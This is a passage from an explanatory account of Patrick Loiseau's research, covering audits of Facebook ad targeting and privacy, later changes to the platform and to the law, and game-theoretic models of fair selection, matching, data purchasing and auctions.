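Facebook made the change in December 2017 and paid the researchers $5,000, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Flaw Could Have Exposed Users’ Personal Info to Advertisers—or Russian Trolls*. A spokesman thanked them and said the company had seen no abuse. Facebook then restored some estimates with new safeguards, but in March 2018 Venkatadri, Mislove, Gummadi and Elena Lucherini found that the estimates could reveal the attributes of a person on a list. Facebook suspended the estimates for all campaigns that used such lists, as MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences* reported. The first study was runner-up for the 2019 Caspar Bowden Award, a prize for research on privacy technology.

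### Who advertises, and what pooled data can reveal

The browser extension became AdAnalyst, a public tool that showed users which advertisers had targeted them over time and what other people targeted by the same advertisers had in common. It resembled the shared tool that Loiseau had proposed in his habilitation.

Andreou, Silva and colleagues, in *Measuring the Facebook Advertising Ecosystem*, used AdAnalyst in 2019 to study advertisers' behaviour. They had data from 622 people, 508 of whom used a version made for the 2018 elections in Brazil. Together these people had received about 235,000 different ads. The main percentages come from the 114 users of the international version:

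- About 20% of the targeting strategies were either potentially invasive, because they used contact details or data from brokers, or opaque, because they used look-alike audiences.
- 79% of users had received at least one ad through targeting based on personal contact details or similar data held by the advertiser.
- 24% of advertisers used more than one attribute, and one used 105.
- 16% of advertisers had fewer than 1,000 "likes", and Facebook had verified the identity of under 7% of these.

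Many advertisers also changed the text of their ads from one user to another. This makes manipulation harder to notice, because no single user sees all the versions, though the team did not consider the practice harmful in itself. The sample was not typical of Facebook users. In the international group, 71% listed a university education on their profiles, compared with 36% of all Facebook users. The study also relied on Facebook's explanations, which the team had already found to be incomplete, so it probably missed many attributes that advertisers used.

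In 2023 Loiseau, Goga, Andreou and Eleni Gkiouzepi published a way to infer an ad's targeting without relying on Facebook's explanations. Volunteers share their attributes and the ads they receive. The researchers then use a maximum likelihood method, as Loiseau had with sampled Internet traffic, to look for the combination of attributes that best accounts for who received each ad.

Suppose that ten of 3,000 volunteers receive an ad, and that all ten like photography and are new parents. If 600 volunteers like photography but only 40 of them are also new parents, the advertiser is much more likely to have targeted both attributes than photography alone, because an ad aimed at all 600 would be very unlikely to reach only people among those 40. The method therefore favours the narrowest description that fits the recipients, whereas Facebook's explanations had favoured the most common attribute.

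The four researchers tested the method with their own ads on Facebook and then in simulations of ads that targeted two attributes. It was usually accurate when at least ten volunteers received the ad. Reaching ten generally requires a few thousand volunteers, regardless of the size of the whole population. AdAnalyst's 622 users would have been too few for most ads, and a larger project would have to persuade thousands of people to share sensitive information about themselves.

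### Changes in law and on the platform

Facebook has removed many of the options that the team examined. It dropped the data brokers' categories in 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of users. In 2019 it settled lawsuits by US civil rights groups and stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postcode. For these ads it also replaced look-alike audiences with a version that ignored those characteristics. Mislove and others found that the new version's audiences were nearly as skewed by age and gender as before. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, removed many interest categories related to health, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

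Press investigations, lawsuits and new laws lay behind these changes, and there is no evidence that the 2018 discrimination paper caused any of them.

In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to abandon the modified look-alike audiences and to correct the delivery of housing ads. Since 2023 its software has compared the people who see a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race, and adjusted delivery to reduce the difference. Meta later extended this to ads for jobs and credit. Eligible users are those who fit the advertiser's targeting, so the software can correct skewed delivery but not a skewed target audience. The representation ratio measures skew in the target audience.

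In the European Union, the Digital Services Act has applied to Facebook since August 2023. It bans showing people ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, and bans showing children ads based on any profiling. Platforms must also tell users the main criteria behind each ad and keep a public archive of ads. The first ban restricts the data used rather than the resulting audience, and Speicher and colleagues had criticised that approach. Its list of sensitive data does not include sex. Equality law does cover sex, and in 2025 official equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated between women and men.

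In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. Disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the team's disparity measure, holds that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Court oversight of Meta's housing settlement was due to end in June 2026. Advertisers now leave more of the choice of audience to Meta's AI, which can treat their selections as suggestions, so an audit of only the advertiser's choices covers less of the targeting process than it did in 2018.

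## Inria and the design of fair selection, matching and allocation, 2017–2026

While the Facebook audits were measuring discrimination in an existing system, Loiseau began to study which rules would be fair. In October 2017 he moved from EURECOM to Grenoble, where he held a one-year university chair in "human-aware learning". He joined Inria as a research scientist in November 2018, in POLARIS, a team it shares with LIG, the Grenoble computer science laboratory.

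From September 2019 to August 2023, he and the computer scientist Marie-Christine Rousset also held a chair at MIAI, Grenoble's institute for artificial intelligence. According to MIAI's *Explainable and Responsible AI*, the chair studied how to explain the results of AI systems and how to guarantee fairness and privacy in tasks such as recommendation and matching. Its partners included Nokia Bell Labs and Naver Labs Europe. Loiseau also worked on topics other than fairness in Grenoble. With his doctoral student Dong Quan Vu, for example, he studied Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited forces among several battlefields.

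### Selecting people whom one measures unevenly

Between 2018 and 2022, Vitalii Emelianov wrote his doctoral thesis on fair selection, under Loiseau and Nicolas Gast of Inria. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had earlier shown that an employer that underrates one group of candidates strongly enough can end up with better candidates if a rule forces it to interview someone from that group.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, removed the bias. Their employer is right about both groups on average but measures one less precisely, perhaps because it has seen fewer such candidates. The estimate of a candidate's quality is

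Ŵ = W + σε,

where W is the true quality, ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ depends on the candidate's group.

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people apply for 200 places. True quality follows the same bell curve in both, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The employer sees the quality of one group exactly, and sees the quality of the other with noise of standard deviation 1. It can rank everyone by the raw estimate. It can apply demographic parity, the requirement that each group be selected at the same rate. Or, if it knows how large the noise is, it can correct for it:

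| Rule | Chosen from the noisy group | Chosen from the other group | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ranking | 138 | 62 | 1.39 |
| Equal quotas | 100 | 100 | 1.50 |
| Correction for noise | 62 | 138 | 1.53 |

The raw ranking takes everyone with an estimate above 1.54. A candidate at that threshold has a true quality of 1.54 if they come from the precisely measured group, but an expected quality of only 0.77 if they come from the noisy group, because on average half of a high estimate there is measurement error. The employer would therefore gain by replacing some of the noisy group's marginal candidates with candidates from the other group who narrowly missed. Equal quotas do some of this by raising the noisy group's threshold to 1.81 and lowering the other group's to 1.28. The correction moves the thresholds further, until the last candidate admitted from each group has the same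 expected quality.

Emelianov and colleagues proved that equal quotas select better candidates than the raw ranking in this model, unless the employer selects exactly half the candidates, when the two rules coincide. If it selects more than half, the raw ranking favours the precisely measured group instead. The weaker 80% rule never lowers the quality of the selection.

The proof assumes that true quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups. In simulations with a heavy-tailed distribution, quotas lowered the quality of the selection by at most 0.1% in some cases and raised it by up to 40% in others. The team also used the marks of 384,977 students in a 2009 entrance examination for Indian engineering schools. They treated the marks as true quality and added artificial noise, usually more for women than for men. When women's marks were much noisier, quotas raised the quality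 of a small selection by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar, quotas lowered quality by about 2%, because more men than women had very high marks.

Quotas on a shortlist are less reliable. If the employer learns candidates' true quality at interview, quotas help when the shortlist is barely longer than the number of places. On a somewhat longer shortlist, they can slightly lower quality and can also leave the final selection less equal than it would be without them.

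The raw ranking favours the group that the employer knows least about, which will often be a minority. But Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* that an employer who knows about the noise will probably correct for it, and then the noisy group loses out. Quotas bring more of that group in but make the selection worse, since the employer was already making the best use of its information. In the example, the loss is the fall from 1.53 to 1.50, and the team proved a general limit on it. They advised policymakers to find out first whether the selector uses group membership. A college that admits students on standardised test scores alone usually does not use it.

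### When candidates respond

In the earlier models, candidates' qualities were fixed. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) let candidates work to improve their chances, which brought in the strategic behaviour that Loiseau had studied at EURECOM. Each candidate chooses an effort m at a cost of Cm²/2, and has a true quality of m on average. The selector corrects for noise, and everyone selected receives the same reward. The game has a unique Nash equilibrium.

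When the reward is small, the results resemble those for fixed qualities, and the noisy group is under-represented if places are scarce. When the reward is large and effort is equally burdensome for both groups, candidates in the noisy group work harder on average, and the precisely measured group is under-represented. If effort is more burdensome for one group, perhaps because its members cannot easily afford preparatory courses, that group is under-represented whichever group is noisier. This difference in burden matters so much more than the noise that better measurement alone would not remove the inequality.

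Demographic parity usually narrows the gap between the two groups' efforts. The group that was losing out usually works harder, because its members now compete for places reserved for them. This can raise the average quality of those selected even when the selector already corrects for noise, which was impossible when qualities were fixed. Emelianov and colleagues also found cases where parity instead lowers quality, so a policymaker would need to know the size of the reward and each group's cost of effort. Candidates may also fail to reach the equilibrium. In simulations where everyone repeatedly chose the best response to the others' latest efforts, effort cycled and averaged above its equilibrium level.

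### FairPlay and Criteo

France's national research agency gave Loiseau €245,160 for four years from March 2021 for FairPlay (*Fair algorithms via game theory and sequential learning*), a project whose name was later used for a team. He proposed to design algorithms that stay fair when decisions are decentralised, people act strategically and the data needed to define fairness are missing. The grant was for work on advertising auctions and on selection for jobs and colleges.

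The FairPlay team followed in March 2022. Perchet, who leads it with Loiseau, is a professor at ENSAE. Criteo AI Lab's *Research team* also lists him as a part-time principal researcher. FairPlay began with five academics and four Criteo employees. By January 2025 it had about ten permanent members and twenty junior ones. The team is based at CREST, a research centre in the ENSAE building, and works from Criteo's Paris offices on Fridays.

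Criteo became known for retargeting, or showing ads to people who have already visited an advertiser's website. It runs marketplaces where automatic systems that rely on user data buy and sell advertising space. The news site ActuIA reported that FairPlay was part of a five-year partnership between Criteo and Inria. Romain Lerallut, who ran Criteo's AI lab, said the company wanted to address "trust, fairness, and privacy" and continue its policy of open research. Inria's deputy director for science, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, spoke of scientific excellence, economic impact and French leadership in responsible AI. The partners promised to publish the team's results and release its code.

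Criteo also has commercial reasons. The company blog *An Expert Community Where Every Voice Matters* links FairPlay's themes to four named Criteo products. Some of the projects it describes prepare for the loss of third-party cookies, files that let advertisers follow people from site to site, though Google later dropped its plan to remove them from Chrome. Another project, which Loiseau worked on, studies how to pay companies for pooling their data. A large company gains less from pooling than a small one, so it may need compensation to take part. The Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, credits each participant with its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. Computing it exactly takes too long for large groups, so the team found a fast approximation. Criteo's interest probably influences the team's questions more than its answers, since most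 of the answers are published proofs that anyone can check.

In June 2022 Loiseau explained the team's purpose in ENSAE Paris' *Study the impact of AI on the design of transparent and fair marketplaces*. He said that hiding people's gender from an algorithm does not prevent discrimination, because other data, such as the sites they visit, can indicate their gender. He also said that the advertiser is not necessarily at fault when an ad reaches a skewed audience, because the decision to show it results from a chain of choices by different agents. Criteo is one of these agents. Loiseau was most concerned about job ads and financial offers, because they are opportunities. Perchet wanted the algorithms to respect overall fairness constraints from the start.

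The founders set up FairPlay for a renewable four-year term, which ended in 2026. Loiseau names himself as its head on his web page, but it is unclear whether the partners have formally renewed the team. He had become a research director by October 2024, when his doctoral student Rémi Castera defended his thesis. He also teaches part-time at École Polytechnique, where he started in 2020, and at ENSAE, where he has been responsible for the computer science courses since 2022.

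### Fair rankings with unequal outcomes

Castera's thesis, which Loiseau supervised with the economist Bary Pradelski of the CNRS, was about matching, the problem of pairing students with colleges or doctors with hospitals. Castera (2024), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Matching Problems*, recalls how American hospitals in the 1940s competed for interns by recruiting them earlier and earlier, eventually almost two years ahead. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed how a central system could avoid such races by producing a stable matching, in which no student and college would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

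In *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (2025), Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski asked whether a stable matching is fair to different groups if every college ranks students fairly. They called a ranking fair if each group's share of the top, middle and bottom places matched its share of the applicants. Their answer depends on how strongly the colleges' rankings of each group agree.

Suppose that two colleges have 520 places each, and that 1,000 students from each of two groups apply. Half of each group prefers each college. The colleges' rankings of a group may be identical or completely unrelated:

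| Groups that both colleges rank identically | First choice, group A | First choice, group B | No place, group A | No place, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 307 | 307 | 480 | 480 |
| A only | 400 | 400 | 600 | 360 |
| Both | 520 | 520 | 480 | 480 |

When the colleges agree only on how to rank group A, each sets an admission threshold that 400 students from each group meet. In group A, the same 400 students meet both thresholds, and the other 600 get no place. In group B, a student rejected by one college still has a 40% chance at the other, so 640 get a place. Neither college's ranking would look wrong if examined alone.

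More students nonetheless get their first choice as the colleges agree more, with the total across the two groups rising from 614 to 800 and then to 1,040. When the colleges want the same students, fewer people meet at least one college's admission cutoff, so the colleges can lower their cutoffs without admitting too many. A student is therefore best off in a group that the colleges disagree about while they agree about everyone else.

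Castera and colleagues proved these effects for two colleges with any degree of agreement between them, and for more than two under certain symmetry conditions. They used simulations for other cases. The model assumes that, within each group, students' preferences are unrelated to their scores.

Such differences in agreement could arise if one group takes a common admissions test more often than another, because colleges will then agree more about that group. Employers who all buy the same screening software may also reject the same people, and this effect will be stronger for groups that the software assesses more uniformly. In Chile, 21.3% of disadvantaged students received priority at a school in 2023 because a sibling attended it, compared with 15.6% of other students, so schools agree less about the disadvantaged group. But sibling priority also helps a student directly, and these figures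 do not separate the two effects.

### Paying for the data that fairness needs

An advertiser that does not know people's gender will find it difficult to keep a selection balanced between men and women. It may be able to buy that information, though often only in rough form. In *Trading-off price for data quality to achieve fair online allocation* (2023), Molina, Loiseau and colleagues studied how much of it to buy and from whom. Mathieu Molina was a doctoral student of Loiseau, Perchet and Gast.

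In their model, T users arrive one at a time. For each user t, the decision-maker buys information from a source kₜ at price p(kₜ), and then sets xₜ = 1 to include the user or xₜ = 0 to leave them out. The aim is to maximise

Σ uₜxₜ − Σ p(kₜ) − T · R((1/T) Σ aₜxₜ).

Here uₜ is the benefit from including the user and aₜ encodes the sensitive attribute. The function R penalizes any imbalance among the people included. It could, for example, penalize the difference between the numbers of men and women. Because R depends on the whole selection, one cannot judge a decision about one user in isolation.

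*Trading-off Privacy for Fair Allocation* (Perchet, Molina and colleagues, 2025), presented at a Criteo symposium in January 2025, gives an example with two sources of information about 1,000 users, half of them men and half women. Half of each sex are good prospects, worth +1 each, and the rest are bad ones, worth −1 each. Source 1 reveals only whether a user is a good male prospect, and source 2 reveals only whether a user is a good female prospect. Both sources are free.

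An advertiser who always uses source 1 can pick out the 250 good men and earn 250, but reaches no women. To balance the sexes, it must also accept people it knows little about, most of whom are bad prospects, and its gains fall to zero. Source 2 has the same problem with the sexes swapped. If the advertiser instead tosses a coin for each user to choose the source, it finds about 125 good men and 125 good women, and still earns about 250. Standard methods, which search for the single best source, would therefore incur a loss proportional to the number of users in this example.

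Molina and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns a good mix as users arrive. It keeps a penalty for each group. If it has included too many men, the penalty on men rises, and the next man is included only if his expected benefit is larger. It also rates each source by the benefit the source brings after current penalties, minus its price. It then picks a source at random, favouring those with higher ratings.

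The team compared this algorithm with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the probabilities in advance, but not each user's attributes. The difference between their expected results, called the regret, grows at most in proportion to √T, where T is the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the bound on total regret is ten times higher, and the bound per user is a tenth as high. No algorithm can guarantee slower growth in general.

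The guarantee assumes that users resemble independent draws from an unchanging population, which is more plausible for a short advertising campaign than for a long one. The algorithm must also know what each piece of information implies, on average, about a user's sensitive attribute. The team suggested learning this from past data, but that data must include the sensitive attribute. The same method works when users protect their privacy by adding noise to what they reveal, with more accurate answers costing more. Perchet concluded from this that fairness and privacy can be reconciled.

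### Shares of opportunity and of surplus

Equal selection rates make less sense when groups differ in what they can receive, for instance because few members of one group are qualified for the available jobs. In *The Price of Opportunity Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems* (2025), Castera, Garrido and colleagues, including Loiseau, Molina and Perchet, compared what each group gets with the most it could get if the other groups were absent. If one group could fill 80 jobs on its own and another 40, but only 90 jobs can be filled in total, a fair allocation gives them 60 and 30, which is 75% of the maximum for each. This allocation fills all 90 jobs, but in other cases fairness leaves some empty. They proved that if people fall into groups at random, fairness does not reduce the number of jobs filled as long as no group is too large.

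Loiseau's work on auctions concerns fairness among the winners. If two winners value an item at 10 and 6 and both pay 5, one gains 5 and the other only 1. *Equitable Auctions* (2024) gives a payment rule under which all winners gain the same amount, the items still go to the bidders who value them most, and nobody has a reason to misstate their value. Losing bidders receive nothing, and each winner's payment depends on their own information about the item's value and on that of the highest losing bidder. When bidders know exactly what an item is worth to them, no winner loses money. When the value is uncertain and partly common to all, as with the right to drill for oil, bidders can expect to gain on average but may lose money in a particular auction.
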